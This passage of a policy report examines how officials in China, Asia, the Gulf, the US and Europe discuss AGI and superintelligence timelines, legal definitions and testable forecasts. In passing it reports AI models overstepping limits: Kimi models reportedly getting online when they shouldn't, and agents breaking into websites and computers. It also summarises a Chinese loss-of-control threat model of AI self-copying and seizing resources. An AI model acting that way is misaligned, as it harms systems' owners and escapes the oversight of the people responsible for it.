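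- independent tests of models, and work on making AI follow human intentions

Chan thinks that, despite the title, this is hardly different from an ordinary AI policy. He is right about the computing power and data, which every AI company needs. The research on alternative methods is more like an attempt to develop AGI, though the city set no date for achieving it.

### The case that Beijing does not expect AGI soon

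Spending provides some of the best evidence for this view. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, written in early 2025 as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, reports that China's industry ministry included general AI in a funding round after the Politburo's statement, but that the projects the ministry described were to have data centres with only 1,024 AI chips by 2025. DeepSeek alone reportedly had about 50,000. The ministry also grouped general AI with the metaverse, a virtual world that technology companies were then promoting.

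In January 2025 the Bank of China promised a much larger sum for AI, 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years. That is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that Stargate's backers intended to spend. The bank's money was also for robots, biological manufacturing and new materials, and state banks usually avoid funding risky research. ChinaTalk decided that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about government policy.

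Chan looked for signs of a secret crash programme, like the "Manhattan Project" for AGI that some people in Washington have proposed for the United States. He thought a government racing for AGI would import as many of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips as it could, take over private data centres to combine their computing power, and stop companies from releasing their best models openly. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these things. It was limiting H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers and was promoting open models.

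This is persuasive evidence against a crash programme, but weaker evidence about what the leaders believe, because they could expect AGI and still let companies build it. The American government has not taken over data centres either, even though Chan describes Washington as preoccupied with AGI.

Chan's third sign has also become less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese AI companies felt no official pressure to close their models that summer, despite public reports that Beijing was considering export limits on the most advanced ones. The Chinese proposal to control exports of model weights, which von der Leyen later cited, followed in October. A government might want such controls because it thinks AGI is near, or because it wants to keep hacking tools or a commercial advantage at home.

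### The case that it is pursuing AGI with less publicity

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Xi's 2018 speech about leading the world in AI theory and controlling key technologies "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". The speech is weak evidence of such ambitions, because a leader who wanted only better factories and weapons could have asked for the same things.

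CSET researchers found stronger evidence in scientific papers that Chinese scientists published between 2018 and 2022. Most of the papers were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI, and the researchers concluded that China's claims to be working towards it were genuine. A later CSET report on Wuhan lists the national government among those that share the goal.

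However, the researchers who studied the papers used AGI to mean "broadly capable artificial intelligence", which is close to what sceptics say the Chinese term means. So some of the disagreement is about the definition. The papers also show what scientists were trying to build, but a scientist can work on AGI for a whole career without expecting it soon.

Gao Wen, who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, came closer to a forecast. In February 2025 he wrote in the People's Daily that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI", according to ChinaTalk. He also called AI the "strategic commanding height" in competition between great powers. The same newspaper had used "strong AI" to mean general AI in 2023, so Gao was saying that the transition to general AI had begun, though he did not say how long it would take.

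The state also supports several institutes with general AI in their names. The best known, in Beijing, was founded by Song-Chun Zhu, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and takes a brain-inspired approach to AGI. Others are in Chongqing and Hefei. Chan points out that they work openly, which makes it harder to argue that the government is hiding its interest in AGI.

Private companies are investing too. In early 2025 Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years to computing for cloud services and AI, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's ultimate goal was AGI. ChinaTalk compares that commitment with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024 alone. More recently, The Wire China argued that two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had surprised people who mistook Beijing's interest in applications for a lack of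 interest in the frontier. These models put Chinese companies near the frontier, but we can't infer from them when the government expects AGI.

Overall, the evidence suggests that China's leaders want the country to be able to build AGI but are in no hurry to do so. This may be partly because Chinese officials hear fewer alarming predictions of when AGI will arrive. Officials in Washington and Brussels got theirs from AI companies, directly or indirectly. Chinese executives often talk about AGI, but Chan finds that they don't predict it as soon as their American rivals do. He considers it rare even for someone to warn, as a senior DeepSeek researcher did, that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years.

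China's leaders could change their minds about AGI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, said in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced about AGI. He added that a country that became convinced late would have to pay more to catch up and might act dangerously. Outsiders also know little about what China's armed forces are planning.

### Loss of control

Chinese regulators wrote about runaway AI before the incidents of 2026. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a September 2024 safety framework that the national internet regulator oversaw. Its drafters would not rule out a future AI getting resources for itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A year later they added that, before doing so, AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. An expert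 commentary on the regulator's website said the aim was to guard against threats to human survival.

The "leap" is the closest Chinese officials have come to describing something like superintelligence. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues, correctly, that nobody would worry about such risks without taking very powerful AI seriously. But the drafters said only that the leap could happen and gave no date, so they were taking precautions against it. Jake Sullivan took a similar position in 2024, when he wanted the American government to be ready for any speed of AI progress.

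In June 2026 the premier, Li Qiang, warned of "risks of losing control of technology" if governments were slow to regulate, according to AFP's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology should "always remain under human control". He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", a phrase quoted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech.

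In September, after Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that he mentioned a third version of the safety framework, which had been published the day before. Guo also said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should have the main role. A leading role for the UN has long suited China, which would have more influence there than over rules written in Washington. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more worried about foreign AI, and wrote that month that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

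### A dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI between their governments. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to continue the talks in November and to set up a channel for their governments to warn each other about AI incidents.

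The White House called the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new American name for AI. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept its own. Two days later, Guo spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

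In November, Bessent described the talks as being about "SI", the official American term for all AI. The term is easy to misread. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, explained the letters as "superintelligence". Bessent expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

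In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both governments would need rules making companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would probably qualify. Chan expected only more serious incidents to qualify, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

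Getting companies to report could be particularly hard in China. Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that American security companies said Moonshot's Kimi models had found ways to get online when they shouldn't have.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, where their governments had planned to settle the channel's details. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report that cites Xinhua. Trump told the summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

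Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA found no mention of such an agreement in the written statements from the meeting.

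## Gulf states, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India

No senior official in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan, Singapore or India seems to have given a personal forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. China's leaders don't seem to have given one either. South Korea's president asked the head of Google DeepMind for a date, and Singapore's digital minister quoted one from Anthropic's chief executive, but neither clearly adopted the date as their own. The table shows the remark from each government that comes closest to a forecast.

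| Government | Speaker | Closest remark | Occasion | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Omar Al Olama, AI minister | One-person companies staffed by AI agents could be worth billions | Abu Dhabi conference, 6 October 2026 | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Abdullah Al-Swaha, communications minister | The world has entered the "age of intelligence" | Davos, January 2026 | None |
| South Korea | Lee Jae-myung, president | People may have to live alongside AI that rivals or surpasses human intelligence | Policy briefing, 16 July 2026 | "Soon" in one English translation |
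| Japan | Sanae Takaichi, prime minister | People could lose control of advanced AI | Online meeting hosted by France, 2026 | None |
| Singapore | Josephine Teo, digital minister | Imagine a country of AI "geniuses" inside a data centre | Training symposium, 29 January 2026 | Within the next year, quoting Amodei |
| India | Ashwini Vaishnaw, IT minister | AI is driving a "fifth industrial revolution" | Business summit, February 2026 | None |

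These officials usually bring up very powerful AI while arguing for something else, such as a data centre, a national model or a training scheme.

### Chips and investment

On 26 October 2026 Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, told an audience in Dubai that "AI can already out-think us". He wanted the UAE to change from an energy exporter to an "intelligence exporter", according to The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026). G42 is building a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt of it is Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Xiao said American companies were coming to the UAE because it could provide computing power now.

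Xiao was advertising what his company sells. Al Olama, who spoke at the same event, was more careful. He expected "disruption on the horizon" for companies and governments, but wanted every worker to see AI as a "force multiplier" rather than a replacement. That would be hard to achieve if AI did most of people's thinking for them, as Xiao thought very likely.

Al Olama had made a bolder prediction earlier that month. In Khaleej Times' *AI agents could create one-person billion-dollar companies, UAE minister says* (2026), he predicted "$20 million or billion-dollar companies" made up of one person and AI agents, but gave no year for either. A billion-dollar company of this kind would probably require something close to AGI, since the agents would have to handle engineering, sales and accounts with a single person in charge, while a $20 million one might need only good software and a good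 idea.

He has a practical reason to avoid dates, because the UAE revises its AI plans often enough to respond to AGI without having predicted it. The National reported that the country's leaders now review these plans every six months instead of annually because the technology keeps changing. They were concentrating on computer vision and self-driving cars in 2017, on language models in 2022, and later on agents.

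None of the six governments' senior officials seems to have openly rejected the AI companies' short forecasts. Al Olama came nearest in November, when he compared AI to earlier technologies that had booms and busts. But he was talking about volatility, and he thought the long-term direction was "only going to be upwards", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE AI minister Al Olama sees industry consolidating* (2026). He said the UAE was "doubling down" on data centres, which politicians elsewhere had lost elections over. The UAE also plans to designate data centres as critical infrastructure and protect them in wartime, after a regional conflict changed some of its plans.

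Saudi Arabia makes investors a similar offer. At Davos in January 2026, Al-Swaha said that the world's energy gap had become a computing gap, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported. In September he told a forum in Silicon Valley that the kingdom could supply computing capacity, capital and customers and was developing more than 14 gigawatts of capacity with private companies, according to Gulf News' *Compute, capital, customers* (2026).

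Arab News' *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* put the country's data-centre capacity at 290.5 megawatts, so that 14-gigawatt total would be about 48 times as much. Humain, an AI company backed by the state's Public Investment Fund, has a joint venture with Cisco and the chipmaker AMD that is meant to reach up to one gigawatt by 2030. On the same trip Al-Swaha met Sam Altman to discuss using Humain's computing power and working together on advanced models.

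Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, uses "intelligence" to mean products. At a technology conference in Riyadh on 31 August, he said the company was "building that intelligence in Saudi Arabia" and listed data centres, chips and its language model ALLaM (Arab News, *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships*, 2026). Neither he nor the Saudi Data and AI Authority, the government's AI agency, seems to have said publicly when AGI will arrive.

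### A national model

South Korea's government has talked about superintelligence more explicitly than the other five. On 9 April 2026, Lee and his aides described it as a step beyond AGI and a core national strategic asset for solving humanity's hardest problems. They also promised more public investment in AI research. His spokesperson's account, reported by the Korean news agency Newspim, gives no date for superintelligence. Participants in the same meeting did give a timeframe for small nuclear reactors, calling the next five years crucial to their development.

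Eighteen days later Lee asked Demis Hassabis when AGI would arrive. Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, told reporters that Hassabis had said it would come into view within five years, perhaps as early as 2030. In the same briefing he quoted Hassabis as saying that only three or four years remained. Counted from that day, five years would end in April 2031, and three or four years would end between April 2029 and April 2030. Newspim's report of the briefing put the five-year forecast in a subheading without Hassabis's name, much as other forecasts had been repeated in Washington without saying who made them.

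Lee did not repeat the date. He told Hassabis that Gemini, Google's chatbot, sometimes gave him absurd answers, and he complained that the world had too few rules for using AI safely. At the meeting, Google promised to open an AI campus in Seoul by the end of the year and to send about ten of its researchers. DeepMind and South Korea's science ministry also agreed to work together on K-Moonshot, a programme that aims to use AI to solve 12 national problems by 2035. That deadline is about five years after the date Hassabis had just given for AGI, which could change how such research is done.

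In July Lee came closer to a forecast of his own. "We may soon have to live alongside AI" that rivals or surpasses human intelligence, he told officials, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee urges stronger safeguards against privacy breaches, deepfake crimes*. But the Korean text in the newspaper Segye Ilbo uses *apeuro*, which means "from now on" or "in the future". The translator seems to have added "soon", which is the only hint of a date. Lee also said only that people "may" have to live with such AI and that it would "perhaps" exceed human intelligence. He compared AI to the discovery of fire and the invention of electricity, which would make it transformative AI, but he was describing its importance rather than when it would arrive.

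His argument for a national model doesn't depend on that forecast. When he took office in 2025, he set out to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Yoon So-jin of the Korean news site iNews24 wrote a year later that the goal had looked rather reckless because the country lacked the infrastructure and technology. The government has since paid for infrastructure and supported Korean models, though experts told Yoon that it still had to show results.

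The American restrictions of June 2026 gave Lee a better argument for building a national model. At the July briefing he spoke of a "Mythos shock" and told officials to prepare for losing access to Anthropic's best model. He compared relying on it to leaving your front gate with someone who could walk away at any time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee meets with OpenAI, Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic chiefs*. This argument holds even if AI never gets much better than Mythos.

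Eight days after the briefing, Lee was in San Francisco, where he asked Anthropic to invest more in South Korea. He met Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Hock Tan, head of the chip company Broadcom, then presented a "San Francisco AI Declaration" at a summit of about 150 people. That day Nvidia and the Korean conglomerate SK Group announced a plan worth more than $500 billion for data centres and advanced memory. The plan includes a two-gigawatt data centre due to open in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit*.

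The sums are uncertain. The two companies had signed letters of intent, according to SFist's *President of South Korea Visits SF During AI Summit* (2026), and such letters usually leave the binding terms for later. SFist cited a Reuters figure of $950 billion for the country's whole push on chips and AI infrastructure. But in June the government had announced three "megaprojects" in chips, AI for robots and machines, and data centres. The Korea Times' *Lee says utilizing Korea's strengths could make it global leader* (2026) valued them at over 4,000 trillion won ($2.68 trillion), which is more than the South Korean economy produces in a year.

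The government had therefore announced its programme about a month before the Nvidia deal, and Lee used the meetings to find partners for it. He also thanked Huang for Nvidia's chips, which a Korean model would still need even though it was meant to be independent. South Korea has an unusual advantage in this trade because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips use. They can profit whoever reaches AGI first, and even if nobody does, as long as companies keep building data centres.

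### Preparing workers

Of the officials in these countries, Teo gave the most specific date, which she took from Amodei. In Singapore on 29 January 2026, she quoted an essay in which he imagined a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. As reported in The Straits Times' *Humans must learn to collaborate with artificial intelligence* (2026), this country would emerge within the next year and have about 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and much faster than a human. That would be superintelligence by about the beginning of 2027. Teo presented the scenario as one way to understand the scale and speed of the progress ahead.

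She used it to argue for training "AI bilinguals", people who know their own profession and can also direct AI systems. Her example was a factory process engineer who learns enough data science to increase production and waste less material. If the AI geniuses Amodei predicted arrived on schedule, they could presumably do this without the engineer. Teo admitted that AI might not always be able to assist people without replacing them, but she wanted to start from that aim.

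Singapore's programme fits a forecast of much slower AI progress. The government wants to train an initial 100,000 AI bilinguals, including lawyers, doctors and financiers, and to help 10,000 companies adopt AI, The Business Times reported in June. Unions, employers and the government have also committed to adopting AI without job losses. They could keep that commitment if AI improves gradually and workers have time to retrain, but it would be very hard to keep if AI supplied the equivalent of 500 geniuses for every newly trained bilingual.

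The UAE is teaching about 80,000 state employees to build and use AI agents, though Omar Al Olama gave no completion date, according to Gulf News' *UAE trains 80,000 government employees to use AI for future growth*. In April 2026 the government announced that agents would work across half of its sectors and operations within two years. In October Al Olama said that AI must earn trust before people give it broader decision-making powers (Ibrahim, 2026, *Omar Al Olama*). That condition may be difficult to reconcile with a fixed deadline.

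His career advice also suggests that he does not expect AGI soon. In a podcast interview reported in Hindustan Times' *UAE AI minister's warning on tech vs humans*, he said that AI would beat humans at highly specialised work and that people could compete only by having broad knowledge. This advice makes sense if AI stays narrow, but broad knowledge would not give people an advantage over an AGI, which would have it too.

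In August 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to train 10 million young people in AI within a year. In a newspaper column, *AGI and India*, Seth (2026) asked what would become of them if AGI arrived, citing Hassabis's belief that it was "close at hand". Seth argued that India could prepare without knowing when AGI would arrive. Modi himself does not seem to have connected the pledge to AGI.

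Lee has prepared for a harsher outcome. On 29 January, the day of Teo's speech, he told his aides that AI robots would soon work around the clock in dark factories without eating or tiring. The Korean word he used this time does mean "soon". The Korean news site OhmyNews reported that Hyundai's workers were then in dispute with the company over its plans for humanoid robots. Lee admitted that he did not understand AI in great detail, but thought it very likely to make society extremely unequal.

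Lee's answer was a "basic society", in which the state helps guarantee everyone's livelihood. In June he told a British publication that South Korea needed something like a basic income to return part of AI's excess profits to the public, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News. Hassabis had agreed in April that AGI would require a new economic model. But Lee had argued for a basic society since he was mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul, long before he cited AI as a reason for it.

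### Practical use

India's ministers say the least about AGI and talk mostly about ordinary uses of AI. When India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026, Vaishnaw said the country was "very focussed" on solving real problems in healthcare, farming and climate change. According to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he also mentioned "AI in the edge", which means running models on phones and other local devices instead of in distant data centres.

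India is still building models. In an interview with Das Gupta (2026), *India entering new industrial era driven by AI, says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the minister said the government was working on applications, models, chips, infrastructure and energy. The Tribune's *AI to outpace all past revolutions; India preparing to lead AI era* (2026) reported his claim that some Indian models had beaten leading foreign systems in tests. Vaishnaw expected AI to change the world faster than any earlier technology, which would justify both the models and the farming projects even without AGI.

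Teo made the clearest case for not building frontier models. In September 2026, eight months after quoting Amodei, she told a UN event that countries do not all need their own and should get help adapting existing ones to their languages and needs. The Business Times' *AI innovation should be measured by impact on people* reported that almost 70 per cent of Singapore's public officers regularly use AI. Singapore has also developed Sea-Lion, a family of open models for South-East Asian languages. Adapting existing models is a reasonable plan for a small country, provided that the owners of frontier models keep selling access to them, but Lee had just decided that South Korea could not count on that.

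In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that "AI will dictate our national power" and announced more than 1 trillion yen for AI, a little over $6 billion. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* reported that more than 100,000 officials would get Gennai, the government's AI tool, from May. The Japan News' *Japan Mulls ¥1 Tril. Investment in AI* (2025) described an accompanying plan to double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute from 30 people to 60. So small a testing staff suggests that the officials behind the plan probably didn't expect machines to match human beings within a few years.

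By May 2026 Takaichi was calling the response to Claude Mythos a "race against time", but she meant finding weaknesses in computer systems before attackers did, according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*. Jiji Press' *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use* reports that in October she ordered a plan, due by the end of the year, to spread the use of AI and speed up economic growth.

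At an online meeting hosted by France, Takaichi also warned that advanced AI systems brought the dangers of loss of control and cyberattacks, and said countries had to work together because both dangers cross borders, according to UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation*. Japan then declined to sign the meeting's closing document. Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said it was too early to commit to any particular approach, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported.

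## What the officials predicted and whether it has come true

Few officials in any of these countries gave a date for AGI or anything like it. The table lists those who did, in order, along with Sriram Krishnan and Bernie Sanders, who made claims about timing without giving a date. Where a speaker gave a number of years, the deadline is that many years after the day of the statement.

| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Deadline | Hedge |
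|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal, US senator | 17 September 2024 | AGI | 2034 to 2044 | "Might" |
| The same | The same | AGI | September 2025 to September 2027 | Reported as "the latest prediction" |
| Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser | 24 October 2024 | Very fast progress that builds on itself | Before 2030 | Reported as one view among experts |
| Ben Buchanan, former White House adviser | 4 March 2025 | "Something like" AGI | January 2029 | Quite likely, but he doubted that full AGI would come by then |
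| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission president | 20 May 2025 | AI approaches human reasoning | End of 2026 | None |
| Sriram Krishnan, White House adviser | August 2025 | AGI is not imminent | None given | None |
| Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister | 29 January 2026 | A "country of geniuses" in a data centre | About January 2027 | Quoted Dario Amodei to show the scale of change |
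| Kim Yong-beom, South Korean policy chief | 27 April 2026 | AGI | April 2029 to April 2031 | Quoted Demis Hassabis |
| Directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 29 November 2026 | Automated research speeds up AI progress considerably | From 2027 | "Might" |
| Bernie Sanders, US senator | 2 December 2026 | AI smarter than human beings | "The very near future" | "Could", attributed to most scientists |

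At least half of these forecasts came from someone the speaker was quoting or summarising. Only von der Leyen named a single year on her own institution's behalf without hedging. Her deadline is easy to check, but she did not explain what AI would have to do to meet it, and neither did most of the others.

### Legal definitions

A legal definition could supply the missing test, but the American renaming order doesn't, because it uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of any ability. The order takes its definition from a statute, which only Congress can change, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

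Congress has put the term AGI into a law without defining it, though the same provision defines artificial intelligence and "innovation ecosystem". The provision, part of the defence act of December 2025, appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It requires the Pentagon to set up a committee led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any in existence, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and study whether adversaries are trying to build them.

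They also kept AGI out of the committee's name. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), to be set up by the same deadline, 1 April 2026. The committee's report, due by 31 January 2027, would be a good place to define AGI, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

The two bills from members of Congress do have definitions, though of superintelligence. In the text that the U.S. Congress published, Hawley and Blumenthal require a system to have three traits at once:

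- It can work effectively by itself for "long stretches of time" in open-ended settings, towards broad objectives.
- It matches or exceeds human mental performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it either matches or exceeds human mental performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the first test, a system can qualify without being better than people.

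The EU's AI Act uses a different category, general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. It puts duties on their developers, and the models behind today's chatbots already qualify. Britain has no frontier AI law that would need a definition.

Suppose a company builds a system that drafts contracts, keeps the accounts, answers customers and does most other office work as well as a competent employee. But if a manager asks it to spend a month merging two payroll systems, it loses track in the second week and someone has to step in to fix the project.

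| Text | Term | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US renaming order | Super Intelligence | Yes, as would a spam filter |
| US defence act | AGI | Unclear, though it probably "approaches" AGI |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Artificial superintelligence | Probably not, because it can't work alone for long |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Artificial superintelligence | Probably yes |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model | Yes |

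The two bills use the same term but would treat the company very differently. The company would have to submit a sufficiently large model for testing under the first bill, but could then sell it. Under the second, the people who built the model could go to prison for 20 years, although many researchers would not even call it AGI.

The answer for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is also less certain than it seems. Nobody has specified how long a "long stretch" is, and a court might decide that a week is long enough. Both bills cover systems that somebody could "easily" modify to qualify. If an engineer could fix the payroll problem in an afternoon by giving the system a better memory, the system might already have the first trait.

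### What AI could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, has a real part of exactly one-half. The function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Checking examples, however many, can't prove the hypothesis, because a single exception further along would disprove it.

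Alpöge published a short note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human could check a proof this long. Instead, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. The kernel is conventional software that follows its instructions exactly, so it does not share the weaknesses of the language model that helped write the proof.

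A bug in the checker could still let an error through, so mathematicians and programmers ran the proof through several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Hong Kong report, the statement Alpöge proved was identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, and so was not an easier statement under the same name. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on 21 November.

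The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved the next day. It can't award the prize before late 2028, but the delay is no reason to doubt the result, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

It is harder to establish how much of the work Claude did. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes about six weeks in which Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. According to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested how long a chain of calculations should be in one technical step. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits he does not yet understand all the proof.

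He is our only source for this account, and he works for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Lean can't verify who thought of a proof, only that it is correct.

Even so, an AI system has now helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 167 years. The answer could not have been in its training data, so this is better evidence of reasoning than most test scores. Sarma and colleagues point out that models often reach top scores on leading tests within two years, and that test questions have leaked into training material.

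But a computer could check the result, as with the problems DeepSeek used to train R1, while much office work can't be checked that way. A person also has to decide which problems are worth solving, as Alpöge did.

METR's measurements give a rough idea of how far AI is from working alone for a month. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people about three hours, with a success rate of four in five. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 53 times as long, so that length would have to double nearly six times. At the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5, this would take until about April 2029. At the faster pace AISI measured for hacking tasks in February 2026, it would take until about August 2028.

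These dates depend on the trend continuing. They might be too late, because developers have released stronger models since May, or too early, because METR's tasks are better defined than most people's jobs. To confirm such a result, METR would need tasks that take people a month, which are slow and expensive to prepare.

The developers' own figures also show that their systems do a lot of work but still need people. In August, Claude did most of the work on only about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks.

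The systems also can't be trusted to work unsupervised, as the Hugging Face attack and the incident with the Australian government website showed. These incidents took considerable skill, but an employee who did such things would probably lose their job, and an AI that does them is not doing the work "about as well as a capable person".

### Predictions that are due or nearly due

The year in von der Leyen's forecast ends in less than a month. Taken literally, the forecast has come true, because she said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, and in mathematics AI has now gone further than that. But she deserves little credit on this reading, because R1's results in mathematics had partly fulfilled the forecast before she made it.

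Others heard a much bolder claim. The Lifeboat Foundation, for example, titled a post that mostly quoted her speech *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* (2025). If she meant AI that reasons about as well as people across most kinds of work, she was wrong about 2026. She had contrasted the new date with 2050, which suggests she meant something momentous, though her spokesperson later denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI.

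The scientists who called her claim "inaccurate" in November 2025 were also making a forecast, since 2026 had not begun. They were right about human-level AI but probably wrong about her literal claim, which was weaker. Their complaint that she had no proper evidence for the date does not depend on how the year turned out.

The prediction Teo quoted from Amodei has a deadline of about the end of January 2027, and the 50 million geniuses will almost certainly not exist by then. One of them might do work like the Riemann proof, but a human mathematician steered that proof, and most of Anthropic's research still depends on people. Teo quoted Amodei to illustrate the pace of change, so a failed prediction would count against him more than against her.

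The shorter range that Blumenthal repeated runs from September 2025 to September 2027. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the start of that range, scored only 57 per cent on a comparison with a well-educated adult, so AGI did not arrive at the early end. To meet the standard in the bill Blumenthal later sponsored, "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", AI would have to improve a great deal in the remaining nine months. But about a fifth of the researchers in October's Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed, and would presumably say the forecast had come true.

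His two ranges also leave a gap between 2027 and 2034, so if AGI arrives in 2030, neither will have been right. A listener could still remember the hearing as an accurate warning, because 2030 would feel soon.

Sceptics can be vague in the same way. Krishnan dismissed the idea of "imminent AGI" without giving a date by which his claim could be judged. More than a year later, he could point out that no system is yet agreed to be AGI, but his critics could reply that most people in 2025 would have considered 2030 imminent.

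Buchanan's prediction runs until January 2029, which falls between the two rough dates for month-long software tasks. It is more likely to come true than those dates suggest, because his looser wording also covers systems that could replace "key parts" of demanding jobs. The imagined office system would easily meet that description, and some existing systems arguably already do.

### How to make a forecast testable

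People who agree on every fact about AI in 2026 could still disagree about whether von der Leyen's forecast came true. If "human reasoning" means solving hard problems, a defender could cite the Riemann proof. A critic would cite the agents that broke into other people's computers, taking the phrase to mean everything a person has to work out during a month in an office. "Approach" is also vague, because it doesn't specify how close AI has to get.

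She could have written something like this:

> We think there is a 10 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2026, at least one AI system on public sale will successfully complete 16 out of 20 office projects that each take a competent employee a month. The system would get the same instructions as an employee and no further help. Managers who do not know whether a person or a machine did the work would judge the results.

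The words "on public sale" prevent arguments about secret models, and "no further help" rules out the kind of steering that Alpöge gave Claude. The imagined office system would clearly fail this test. Another official might prefer an easier one, but everybody would know in advance what the test was.

The percentage is useful even though one result can't prove it wrong. If the Commission gave 50 different events a 10 per cent chance and about five happened, people would have good reason to trust its numbers. If 25 happened, that would show its estimates were far too low.

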